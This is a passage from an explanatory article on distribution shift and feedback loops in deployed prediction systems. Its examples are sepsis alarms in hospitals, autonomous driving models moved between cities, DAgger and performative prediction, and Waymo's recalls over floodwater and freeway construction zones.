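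A default threshold from the developer has the same weakness. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, report that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation. They applied it, with an untuned version 2 of the model, to 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals, where it caught 62% of septic patients with a PPV of 14.5%. Based on the table, a threshold of 25 would catch fewer than 60% of septic patients at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three systems.

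### Why a higher AUROC need not mean a better model

The AUROC averages over pairs of one septic and one non-septic patient, so it depends on who the non-septic patients are. Suppose a model ranks septic patients above people with minor complaints 98% of the time, and above seriously ill people without sepsis 75% of the time. If a share a of the non-septic patients have minor complaints, then

AUROC = 0.98a + 0.75(1 − a)

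With a = 0.30 this gives 0.82, and with a = 0.74 it gives 0.92. These are the lowest and highest values Wong and colleagues found, and here a single unchanged model produces both. The numbers 0.98 and 0.75 are invented, but Tuttle and colleagues found the same effect in real patients. The AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34, 0.86 for those between 34 and 69, and only 0.75 for older ones. The overall AUROC was still 0.86, even though more than half of the septic patients were in the oldest group, because it includes many easy comparisons, such as a septic 80-year-old with a healthy 25-year-old. The same effect let a network recognise the hospital instead of the pneumonia.

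Length of stay also affects these results, because the table reports AUROC and specificity per patient, and one high score at any time during a stay is enough for a false alarm. A typical patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. When each score was judged against what happened in the next four hours, specificity was 96% at both. Most of the gap between 83% and 96% per patient therefore seems to come from how long people stayed.

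Longer stays do not fully explain the difference, since the four-hour AUROC was still 0.75 at Michigan and 0.86 at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues think the model more easily recognises infections that patients bring with them than the more complex ones they acquire in hospital. Michigan and Oregon, the two sites made up only of large referral hospitals, had fewer septic cases that began in the emergency department and the lowest AUROCs. Four sites are too few to separate this explanation from the others.

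A model's measured performance can depend more on whether the evaluation counts patients or scores than on which hospital it covers. At the Boston-area hospitals, the AUROC fell from 0.86 per patient to 0.62 when Tuttle and colleagues tested, hour by hour, whether the model predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The PPV fell to about 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct one. They argue that the per-patient method overstates a model's performance because it considers only the hours before sepsis for septic patients but takes the highest score of the entire stay for everyone else. Two hospitals' figures are therefore comparable only if both used the same method.

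### From Boston to Singapore

The public dataset nuScenes contains recorded drives from Boston, where cars keep to the right, and Singapore, where they keep to the left. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses these drives to test SparseDrive, a neural network that turns camera images into a planned path. The network was trained only on drives from Boston and tested on drives from three districts of Singapore. The path error is the distance between the planned path and the car's actual path, averaged over the next one, two and three seconds.

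| District | Path error | After adaptation | Collision rate | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | not tested | 0.01% | not tested |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

The path error roughly doubled. The collision rate rose tenfold or more, but a rate of 0.01% must come from very few events, so the size of that increase is uncertain.

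Unlike Michigan's patients, Singapore's streets do not seem to be inherently harder. A version of SparseDrive trained on both cities had a path error of about 0.62 m on test drives from both (with adaptation, which changes little on clear images), close to the Boston figure. If Singapore were inherently twice as hard as Boston, this average should have been well above that.

The adaptation in the table happens while the car is driving and needs no labels. It adjusts fewer than one in a thousand of SparseDrive's parameters, using two signals. One rewards the network for being confident about the objects it detects. The other compares the position the network planned a moment ago with the car's actual position now. If an adjustment would not have improved the earlier plan, the method discards it. Fang and colleagues recovered between 10% and 36% of the lost path accuracy and reversed between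 8% and 46% of the increase in collisions.

The second signal may be weaker in practice. A human drove the car in these recordings, so its position shows what a driver in Singapore chose to do, and the network is in effect imitating a local driver. A car that follows its own plans would mostly end up where it had planned to go, whether or not the plan was good. Fang and colleagues let five adapted models steer in a simulator, and the driving score improved for all five, but they tested noisy images on ten routes, not a new city.

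### How much comes from the rules and how much from the scenery

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, tested a driving model that uses no cameras. It receives the positions of lanes and nearby vehicles directly from a simulator, so differences in how cities look cannot affect its driving. When they trained it to imitate human drivers in Boston and tested it on Singapore's streets, it reached its goal in 42% of cases.

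In most failures, the car left the road. This happened in 36.0% of all cases, while the car collided in 3.9% and ran out of time without doing either in 20.5%. Some cars both left the road and collided. In the opposite direction, a model trained in Singapore kept to the left in Boston and hit an oncoming car head-on within four seconds. Like the earlier frailty example, this concept shift would become a covariate shift if the inputs included the driving side and the training data covered both sides.

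The move caused only part of the 58% failure rate. A model trained on the same number of examples to imitate drivers in Singapore failed to reach its goal there in 45% of cases. A fairer estimate of the effect of moving is therefore about 13 points, and the remaining failures reflect how little a model learns from 3,200 nine-second scenes.

To adapt the model, Wang and colleagues used a method called NOMAD, which takes the new city's lane map, speed limits and traffic density, but no recordings of local drivers. Copies of the model drive among one another on the map and are rewarded for reaching the goal and penalized for crashing or leaving the road. Another penalty keeps the model close to the human driving style it learned in Boston. The adapted model reached its goal in 87% to 94% of cases, depending on which stage of training they chose. The share of cases in which it left the road fell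 to 0.9%.

A model that had the same practice on Boston's map improved much less when tested in Singapore, so the local map matters. Adding recordings of drivers in Singapore to the training brought only a modest further gain.

The 94% success rate does not establish that the model drives safely. Human paths replayed in the simulator, in the coarse steps the model must use, succeeded in only 88% of cases, so the measure misses some of what makes driving good. In the main test, every moving vehicle also ran the same adapted model, so the vehicles shared driving patterns that real drivers in Singapore may not have. Wang and colleagues list local driving culture among the things a map cannot supply, and do not claim the model is ready for the road.

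A city's appearance also matters. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests three kinds of model on a move from Singapore to Boston. The first two rows of the table compare models trained on both cities with models trained on Singapore alone. The third row adds synthetic images that give known road layouts the look of Boston.

| Training data | Detecting objects (mAP, higher is better) | Mapping the road (IoU, higher is better) | Path error |
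|---|---|---|---|
| Both cities | 16.5 | 76.0 | 0.87 m |
| Singapore | 10.2 | 43.5 | 1.05 m |
| Singapore and synthetic images | 13.1 | 50.8 | 0.98 m |

The synthetic images closed almost half of the gap in detection, about a third of the gap in path error and less than a quarter of the gap in mapping. When Qian and colleagues made the images look like Singapore instead, detection reached 11.2 and mapping 46.1, so roughly a third of the detection and mapping gains came from having extra images of any kind. Path error rose to 1.17 m with the Singapore-style images, higher than with no synthetic images.

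The first row probably overstates the loss from leaving Boston out. The models trained with Boston data had more than twice as many training examples as the ones trained on Singapore. Boston's recordings also come from a single district, the Seaport, so some test streets may also appear in the training data, which would make them easier to map. The seafloor classifier had a similar advantage on cruises that were partly in its training data.

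### What a model has to learn to survive a move

Two cities differ in hundreds of ways. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) instead changes one thing at a time in CARLA, a driving simulator. The benchmark has 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something the models did not encounter in training, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Because the location is the same, the comparison isn't affected by some places being harder to drive in than others.

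Across seven learned models, the success rate fell by 22.8% of its original value on average. SimLingo, which builds on a vision-language model, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. Perception errors were not the only cause, because PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator and still fell from 85.0% to 58.0%. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones from one construction site but left the large warning sign, PlanT's combined score for driving and success went from 100 to 0.

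PlanT had apparently learned to change lanes at cones rather than to avoid whatever blocked its way. This shortcut would fail in any city that marks its roadworks differently. Four of the stronger models lost only 7.2% of their combined score when they had to brake for something that looked unfamiliar, but 53.6% when they had to behave in an unfamiliar way, such as by waiting behind a complete blockage.

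A hand-written driving program lost only 1.8% of its success rate on the same routes, so the new situations are solvable. The comparison is not fair, however, because the researchers had extended the program to handle those situations. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran all the tests in a simulator and do not claim that the drop would be the same size on real roads.

### Whether a model should work everywhere

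The sepsis studies mostly favour local testing. Wong and colleagues recommend that every health system check version 2 on its own patients, and Ostermayer and colleagues reach the same conclusion about version 1. On this view, a model is valid only at a certain place and time. The four thresholds are strong evidence for this, since more testing at Emory would not have revealed the right threshold for Michigan.

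The opposite view is that a model which needs repair at every new site has learned the wrong things. PlanT's cones are an example. Tuning it on another city's roadworks might teach it to look for that city's barriers, and it would fail again when a contractor used different ones. A local test would not reveal this if the test routes had the familiar barriers. A sepsis alarm tuned to one hospital's ordering habits may also pass its local test and then fail when those habits change. Broad training data and inputs closer to the causes of the outcome would help at every site.

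Local testing also requires many patients. Measuring sensitivity to within 5 points takes 738 septic patients under Hoeffding's inequality, or about 22,000 visits if sepsis is as frequent as in the study by Wong and colleagues (3.3%). A less cautious formula still requires about 370 septic patients, or 11,000 visits. A large system like MetroHealth has that many visits in a few months, but a small hospital might need a year or more, and by then its patients and records may have changed. Small hospitals could pool their data with neighbours, but they would have to assume that the neighbours are similar.

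Whether a driving system should work the same everywhere or adapt to each city depends on the part of the task. Recognising that something blocks the road should work everywhere, and a car that has to relearn it in each city is unsafe in all of them. Which side to drive on depends on local rules. NOMAD's results suggest that developers can supply much of this local knowledge through a map, at far less cost than recording months of driving. Companies still expand robotaxi services largely city by city.

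A hospital can test a system locally without tuning it, and the evidence for testing at each site is much better than the evidence for tuning. Even without tuning, the hospital has to set its threshold from local data. It is unknown whether tuning version 2 improves its ranking of patients, because all four health systems in the large study had tuned it, leaving no untuned copy for comparison. Tuttle and colleagues cite a tuned version with an AUROC of 0.89 per patient and 0.84 per score, compared with 0.86 and 0.62 for their untuned version, but the two studies had different patients. A health system could find out by running a tuned and an untuned copy on the same patients, with one of them silent, as the four health systems did with version 1.

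## When a system's own decisions change its data

The i.i.d. assumption can fail as soon as a hospital switches on an alarm, even if the hospital tested the alarm on its own patients and set its own threshold. Staff respond to the alarms, so the records now describe patients whose care the model has influenced. Unlike temporal drift from outside causes, this shift comes from the model itself and can occur even when the model works as intended.

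### Treatment that hides the risk

Suppose an alarm flags 1,000 patients, of whom 300 would deteriorate without extra care. The staff treat all 1,000 and prevent half of the deteriorations. The records then show 150 deteriorations, so the alarm's positive predictive value (PPV) appears to be 15% instead of 30%. If the treatment had prevented all 300, the PPV would appear to be zero.

This is a concept shift, because patients with the same readings now have a different recorded risk. It may also explain part of the decline in Kopanitsa's four hospital systems. If staff successfully treat the patients with the highest predicted risks, those predictions will look too high, which lowers the calibration slope and intercept. But this effect could explain a continuing decline only if staff acted on the predictions more and more.

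Retraining on such records can undo the benefit. A model trained on the latest year would give these patients a risk of 15%. An alarm set to fire at 20% would not fire for them, and 300 of the next year's 1,000 patients would deteriorate. The next retraining would raise the estimate back to 30%, and the alarm would start firing again. Keeping older records only delays the problem. If the training data include one year of records from before the alarm, the average risk falls below 20% after three years of use.

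Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, describe the general problem: if a score already drives treatment, an updated score that replaces it will be miscalibrated. Other models can suffer too if they learn from the same records, according to a simulation study described in the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*

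The size of the effect depends on how often an alarm changes the outcome. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, an alarm for patient deterioration that a Toronto hospital has used since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then simulated retraining. In the scenario closest to what they observed, an alert saved the patient in about 10% of cases. They estimate that training on data changed by the alerts lowers AUROC by less than 2% at each retraining, but that the losses accumulate.

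Colacci and colleagues suggest that removing flagged patients who did not deteriorate before retraining may help. But this selects patients by their outcome, which introduces another bias. In the example, it would discard 850 of the 1,000 flagged patients and keep the 150 who deteriorated, so the risk estimated from the new records alone would be 100%. Removing all flagged patients is safer because it selects by the model's inputs, but it leaves no new data on the patients who matter most.

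A hospital could measure the untreated risk by withholding the alarm for a random tenth of the flagged patients. Of those 100 patients, 30 would deteriorate, including 15 whom treatment would have saved.

### False alarms that come true

Acting on a wrong prediction can also make it come true. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) consider a model that wrongly predicts that an intensive care patient will die. If doctors believe it and give palliative care instead of treatment, the patient may die, and the prediction will then look correct in the records.

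The effect can be large. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients would die whatever the model predicts, and that the model flags 600 of them along with 1,800 of the other 9,000, a false positive rate of 20%. If being flagged leads to the deaths of all 1,800, the records show 2,800 deaths, of which the model predicted 2,400. Its sensitivity then appears to be 86% instead of the true 60%, and its PPV 100% instead of 25%.

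Suppose the hospital retrains the model on these records and resets the threshold to flag 20% of recorded survivors. If the model has learned the false labels perfectly, it flags the same kinds of patients as before plus a fifth of the remaining 7,200. The actual false positive rate is then (1,800 + 1,440)/9,000, or 36%. After another round of retraining, it is 49%.

Adam and colleagues simulated this loop with records of 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. They changed the label of each false alarm from survival to death and updated the models year by year. A random forest updated every year did much better than one trained only on data up to 1997 when the labels were clean, but did worse than it under the feedback loop.

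In a logistic regression, the false positive rate kept rising while the AUROC stayed stable, even on test patients whose labels were correct. The feedback loop had moved the threshold but had little effect on the ranking of patients. Refitting on only the past year's records can help against temporal drift, but here it was one of the worst ways to update the model because it discarded the older, correct labels.

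The false positive rate rose more slowly when the simulated doctors followed only some of the predictions. Removing every flagged patient from the new records worked best, and nearly as well as removing only the false labels. Part of that gain may not come from breaking the feedback loop, because removing these patients improved the AUROC even without one. Adam and colleagues call their work a worst-case analysis. In real hospitals, many patients wrongly predicted to die would survive.

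*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), by the same team, examines what makes the loop stronger. It covers only wrong predictions that come true, and treats correct alarms that prevent an outcome as a different problem. The threshold mattered a great deal. The threshold with the best initial F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, gave a false positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a 9% rate was slightly worse at first but better on average after a few years.

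Complex models were more vulnerable. With a false positive rate of 20%, a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than a logistic regression because it could fit the false labels more closely, although the network was the better model when it had enough clean data. Standard ways of limiting overfitting reduced the damage substantially. Updating more often did significant harm only when the hospital dropped old records from the training set.

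Corrupted labels are hard to find afterwards, because they match what the model had already predicted for those patients. In a set of credit records, none of the three methods tested found them more reliably than chance. A silent trial, in which staff do not see the model's predictions, cannot reveal the problem either, because nobody acts on the predictions.

### Small errors that compound on the road

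A driving system changes its own data much faster, because each steering command affects what the cameras see next. Suppose a developer trains a policy (a rule that turns observations into actions) to copy human drivers. The policy steers slightly too far right and brings the car close to the kerb. The human drivers never drove there, so the training data contain no examples of returning to the middle of the lane from that position. The policy is now more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car even further from the positions in the training data.

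Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse this process. Let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's choice in situations the expert encounters, and let T be the number of decisions in a drive. Each decision has a cost between 0 and 1. J(π) is the expected total cost of policy π, and J(π\*) is the expert's. For plain imitation,

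J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

One factor of T appears because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, and the other because a single mistake can spoil all the remaining decisions, up to T of them.

A better bound holds if ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

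J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε

If an expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can put the car where even an expert cannot recover, u may be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the results are:

| Assumption | Extra cost, in mistakes per drive |
|---|---|
| Errors do not affect later situations | 0.1 |
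| Plain imitation, upper bound | 10 |
| Trained on its own situations, u = 1 | at most 0.1 |
| Trained on its own situations, u = 5 | at most 0.5 |
| Trained on its own situations, u = 100 | at most 10 |

So an error rate of one in a thousand, measured on human drives, can mean as many as ten mistakes in a drive of 100 decisions. Ten is the worst case, but Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem, in which each output becomes the next input, where their formula gives nearly half that many (4.7) with the same numbers. Doubling the length of the drive raises the bound for plain imitation to 40, but the bound for u = 1 only to 0.2.

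Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which trains a policy on the situations it reaches itself. The expert drives first, and the developer trains a policy on the recordings. The policy then drives while the expert gives the right action for each situation the policy reaches. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy and repeats the process. At the end, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

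The guarantee for DAgger also requires the training loss to be bounded and strongly convex, meaning it curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, even with unlimited drives in each round, and the bound includes an extra constant. The ε in this bound is the average error of the best single policy over everything the successive policies encountered. This can exceed the error on human drives, because staying in a lane is easier than returning to it. If ε were 0.01 instead of 0.001, the term for u = 1 would be 1 mistake instead of 0.1.

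DAgger also needs an expert who can judge the situations the policy creates and a safe place for a bad policy to drive, and a recorded dataset provides neither.

### Planners that are pushed off course

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) presents a benchmark that tests how well driving planners recover from such errors. The planners receive the positions of the road and other road users directly, so the benchmark excludes mistakes in reading camera images. In the state-drift track, the simulator adds noise to each planner's acceleration and steering commands. This noise can be independent, changing at every step like mechanical jitter, or correlated, persisting for about half a second, more like a crosswind.

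The table gives scores out of 100 at the strongest noise level, with other vehicles replaying their recorded paths. A serious safety violation reduces a scenario's score to zero.

| Planner | No noise | Independent noise | Correlated noise | Loss under correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 49% |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 41% |
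| PLUTO (imitation with added rules) | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 32% |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 24% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 7% |

When the other vehicles reacted to the car, CaRL lost 8%, its largest loss on these routes. Without noise, it was about one point ahead of PLUTO and PDM-Closed, so an ordinary test would have shown little difference between them.

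Correlated noise harmed performance more than independent noise, even though it was typically only about half as large with the chosen settings. Independent errors partly cancel out, while correlated errors keep pushing the car in the same direction. In one example, Diffusion Planner drifted from the centre of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed centred.

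CaRL learned by trial and error in a simulator, where it had to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. This gave it the same kind of experience as DAgger, without an expert to label each situation. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because CaRL's training reward also resembled the benchmark's score and CaRL is the only reinforcement-learning planner in the comparison. The imitation planners had also trained on some artificially perturbed positions, but this was evidently not enough. PDM-Closed learned nothing from human drives and still lost 24%, so failed imitation cannot fully explain why noise lowers scores.

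### When repeated retraining settles down

The hospital alarm and the driving policy are both cases of what Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Their theory replaces the fixed distribution P(X,Y) with D(θ), the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ. It also covers people who change their behaviour to get a better result from a model. The performative risk is

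PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z = (X,Y) drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ now changes both the predictions and the cases. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all models. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest risk of all models on the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining a stable model on enough of that data returns the same model.

In a variation of the hospital example, staff give more care to patients with higher predicted risks instead of responding to a fixed threshold. The care given at a predicted risk of 30% still prevents half of the deteriorations, and the number prevented is proportional to the predicted risk. If the model predicts a risk p for all 1,000 patients, the share who deteriorate is 0.30 − 0.5p. With repeated retraining, the predictions are 30%, 15%, 22.5%, 18.75% and so on, approaching 20%.

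| Predicted risk | Patients who deteriorate | Performative risk (squared error) |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, after the first retraining | 225 | 0.180 |
| 20%, stable | 200 | 0.160 |
| 27.5%, optimal | about 163 | 0.149 |
| 30%, the untreated risk | 150 | 0.150 |

The stable model predicts a 20% risk of deterioration, and 20% of patients deteriorate, so it is perfectly calibrated. But 50 more patients deteriorate than under the original model. An auditor checking the hospital's records would find nothing wrong. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes stability as optimality that the model's own data cannot refute.

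The optimal model has the lowest prediction error, but it isn't the best for these patients either. Performative risk counts deteriorations only through the loss function, and a model can lower its squared error by making outcomes more predictable, even if they get worse. When predictions are self-fulfilling, the optimal model's predictions can even be more extreme than the true probabilities. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose feature X is either 1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + kθX, where k is the strength of the feedback. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − k) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2k). With μ = 0.1 and k = 0.3, the optimal model predicts heads 75% of the time when X = 1, although the coin lands heads only 67.5% of the time. The more extreme prediction makes the coin less random, and so easier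 to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and D(θ) does not change too much when θ changes. Each retraining then shrinks the distance to the stable model by at least a constant factor. In the hospital example, the distance halves each time because a one-point rise in predicted risk lowers the share of patients who deteriorate by half a point. If the same rise lowered that share by more than one point, each retraining would overshoot by more than the last. The alarm with a fixed threshold keeps switching on and off because D(θ) changes too sharply. A tiny change in predicted risk around 20% decides whether all 1,000 patients get extra care.

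If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge. The theory also requires that a given model always produce the same distribution, which rules out drift over time from other causes.

Stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is strongly convex and there are further limits on how fast the loss and D(θ) can change. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasise in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart without such conditions. They develop methods that minimise the performative risk directly, instead of retraining until the model stops changing.

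A more useful target for a hospital may be the risk a patient would have if the model were not in use. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that a model of this risk remains stable, under certain assumptions, if developers re-estimate it from data collected both before and after deployment, although it does not minimise performative risk. In the example, it would keep predicting 30%, and 150 patients would deteriorate instead of 200. Its predictions would look too high compared with the hospital's records for as long as the treatment worked.

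## Driverless cars and conditions that test miles seldom contain

A driving system that recovers well from its own errors can still meet conditions that rarely came up in its test drives, such as a flooded road or a police officer directing traffic by hand. Suppose such a condition occurs once in 100,000 miles in the city where a company tests its cars and once in 2,000 miles in the next city. If the cars mishandle 2% of encounters in both cities, then over a million miles in each, they would have 0.2 expected failures from 10 encounters in the first city and 10 expected failures from 500 encounters in the second.

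If failures are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is e^(−0.2), or 82%, in the first city and e^(−10), or about one in 22,000, in the second. The two cities differ only in the number of encounters, so this is a covariate shift. A developer who knew the new frequency could weight each encounter in the test record by 50, but there is an 82% chance that the record would contain no failures to weight.

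Ten encounters without a failure are also weak evidence of how well the cars cope. Cars that fail in 26% of encounters would still get through ten without a failure 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the company can only rule out failure rates above 26%. In the second city, a 26% failure rate would mean about 130 failures in a million miles. If the true rate is 2%, the company would have to drive 15 million miles in the first city to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, but only 300,000 in the second.

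### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Deaths are rare enough to cause the same difficulty even if conditions never change. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles without a death would show that driverless cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The American rate they used was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car has a death rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

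n = ln(20) / r = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles, and measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

The calculation assumes that later miles have the same mix of conditions as the earlier ones. A car might have 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles on dry roads and 20 in heavy rain. If 1% of its miles are in heavy rain, its overall rate is 0.7, well below the human average. If 10% are, the rate is 2.45, more than twice that average.

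Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, lists 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix account for 89% of those miles, and Atlanta for 3%. Even if nobody had died in them, they would be much better evidence about Phoenix than about a city with frequent floods. The miles also come from a long series of software releases, each a new rule with its own risk.

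### The operational design domain

A company can avoid part of this problem by keeping its cars out of conditions it has not tested. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system is meant to operate. It might include mapped city streets but exclude freeways and heavy snow. In importance-weighting terms, restricting cars to the ODD keeps p_use(x) at zero wherever p_train(x) is zero or tiny.

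The ODD also limits what a safety record can prove. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the ODD is part of any safety claim, so a company that extends the claim to new conditions needs new evidence.

Keeping a car within its domain depends on the car detecting when it has left. A map is enough to keep it off certain streets, but recognising fog, deep water or a lane that closed an hour ago depends on sensors and software that may work badly in those conditions. Weather warnings help only if they arrive in time. If they kept the cars away from 90% of the 500 encounters in the second city, 50 would remain, and the expected failures would fall from 10 to 1 if the failure rate stayed at 2%. But the 50 that came without warning may well be harder, and if the cars mishandled 10% of them, there would still be 5 failures.

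Other makers face the same difficulty. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with the "Full Self-Driving" feature switched on. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Unlike a Waymo robotaxi, these cars require a human driver to supervise. The agency had not found fault by opening the investigation, but was examining whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond properly, which is an example of the operational design domain (ODD) problem.

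### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recall filings describe what went wrong in more detail than crash statistics do. Waymo owns the cars, so a recall usually means an over-the-air software update.

| Recall | Vehicles | Problem | Remedy at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting chains, gates and similar barriers | Software update, complete by December 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses | Software update, complete in November 2025 |
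| May 2026 | 3,791 | Driving into floodwater on faster roads | Limits on weather and location, with a final fix to follow |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | Software update in June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, with a final fix to follow |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moving off against an officer's signal | Software update, complete on 6 November 2026 |

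A recall alone does not show distribution shift, because a car can fail either when a situation is unlike its training data or when its programmers chose a bad rule for a situation it recognises. The first recall in the table could be either. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reports that the software sometimes failed to detect thin or semi-stationary objects, which led to at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024. Chains across a road, for example, may have been rare in the training data, but they are also hard to see.

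### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the water swept it into a creek.

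The car had recognised the hazard, and the documented fault was in its response, so more pictures of floods in the training data would not necessarily have helped.

Distribution shift may still have contributed, because how a car should respond to water depends on how often the water is deep. Waymo's cars first drove in sunny places such as Phoenix and only later where the weather is more difficult, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Waymo-Robotaxis haben Problem mit überfluteten Straßen* (2026). Glen Chou of Georgia Tech told WSB-TV that such cars typically struggle to estimate a puddle's depth precisely (*Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue*, 2026).

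A car in this position has to rely partly on how common deep water is. Suppose a certain sensor reading multiplies the odds of deep water by 20. In a city where one patch of water in 1,000 is too deep, the reading means a 2% risk, and slowing down may be sensible. If one patch in 20 is too deep, the same reading means a 51% risk, and the car should stop. A rule that worked in Phoenix could therefore be dangerous in San Antonio, even if the sensors and the appearance of floods were the same in both cities. The filing does not establish that this happened.

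Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its cars may drive. On the day of the accident, it restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of floods on faster roads. A month later, on 20 May, another empty car got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta. Waymo uses weather warnings to judge road conditions, but the Rhein-Zeitung reports that this car got stuck before one was issued. The company then suspended service in six southern cities.

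Advance warning was not always enough either. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that on 18 November one Waymo blocked a flooded junction in San Francisco and another broke down elsewhere in the city, although the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet. Waymo stopped all Bay Area rides before the next storm, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). A full suspension does not depend on a car recognising deep water, but it leaves the city without the service.

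### Freeway construction zones

The construction-zone failures fit covariate shift better, because Waymo itself had recently extended the domain by offering driverless freeway rides to the public, starting in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said of freeways that "the edge cases are different" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

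The first cases occurred five months later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

The Phoenix events look like failures to recognise something unfamiliar. For the Bay Area, the filing lists two possible causes, a failure to recognise the construction zone and a decision to prioritise avoiding other freeway hazards. Only the first suggests distribution shift. The software update addressed both and also made cars slow down when they detect a possible construction zone.

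Twelve of the thirteen events happened on two days. Every car runs much the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next to arrive probably will too, just as neighbouring video frames tend to produce the same error. The thirteen events may therefore provide little more information than three independent ones about how often the software mishandles closures.

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Its cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November three cars entered a construction zone on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. The next day a car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling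 its cars an "imminent hazard". These incidents came after corrective measures for the May events, according to *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (CBS News, 2026).

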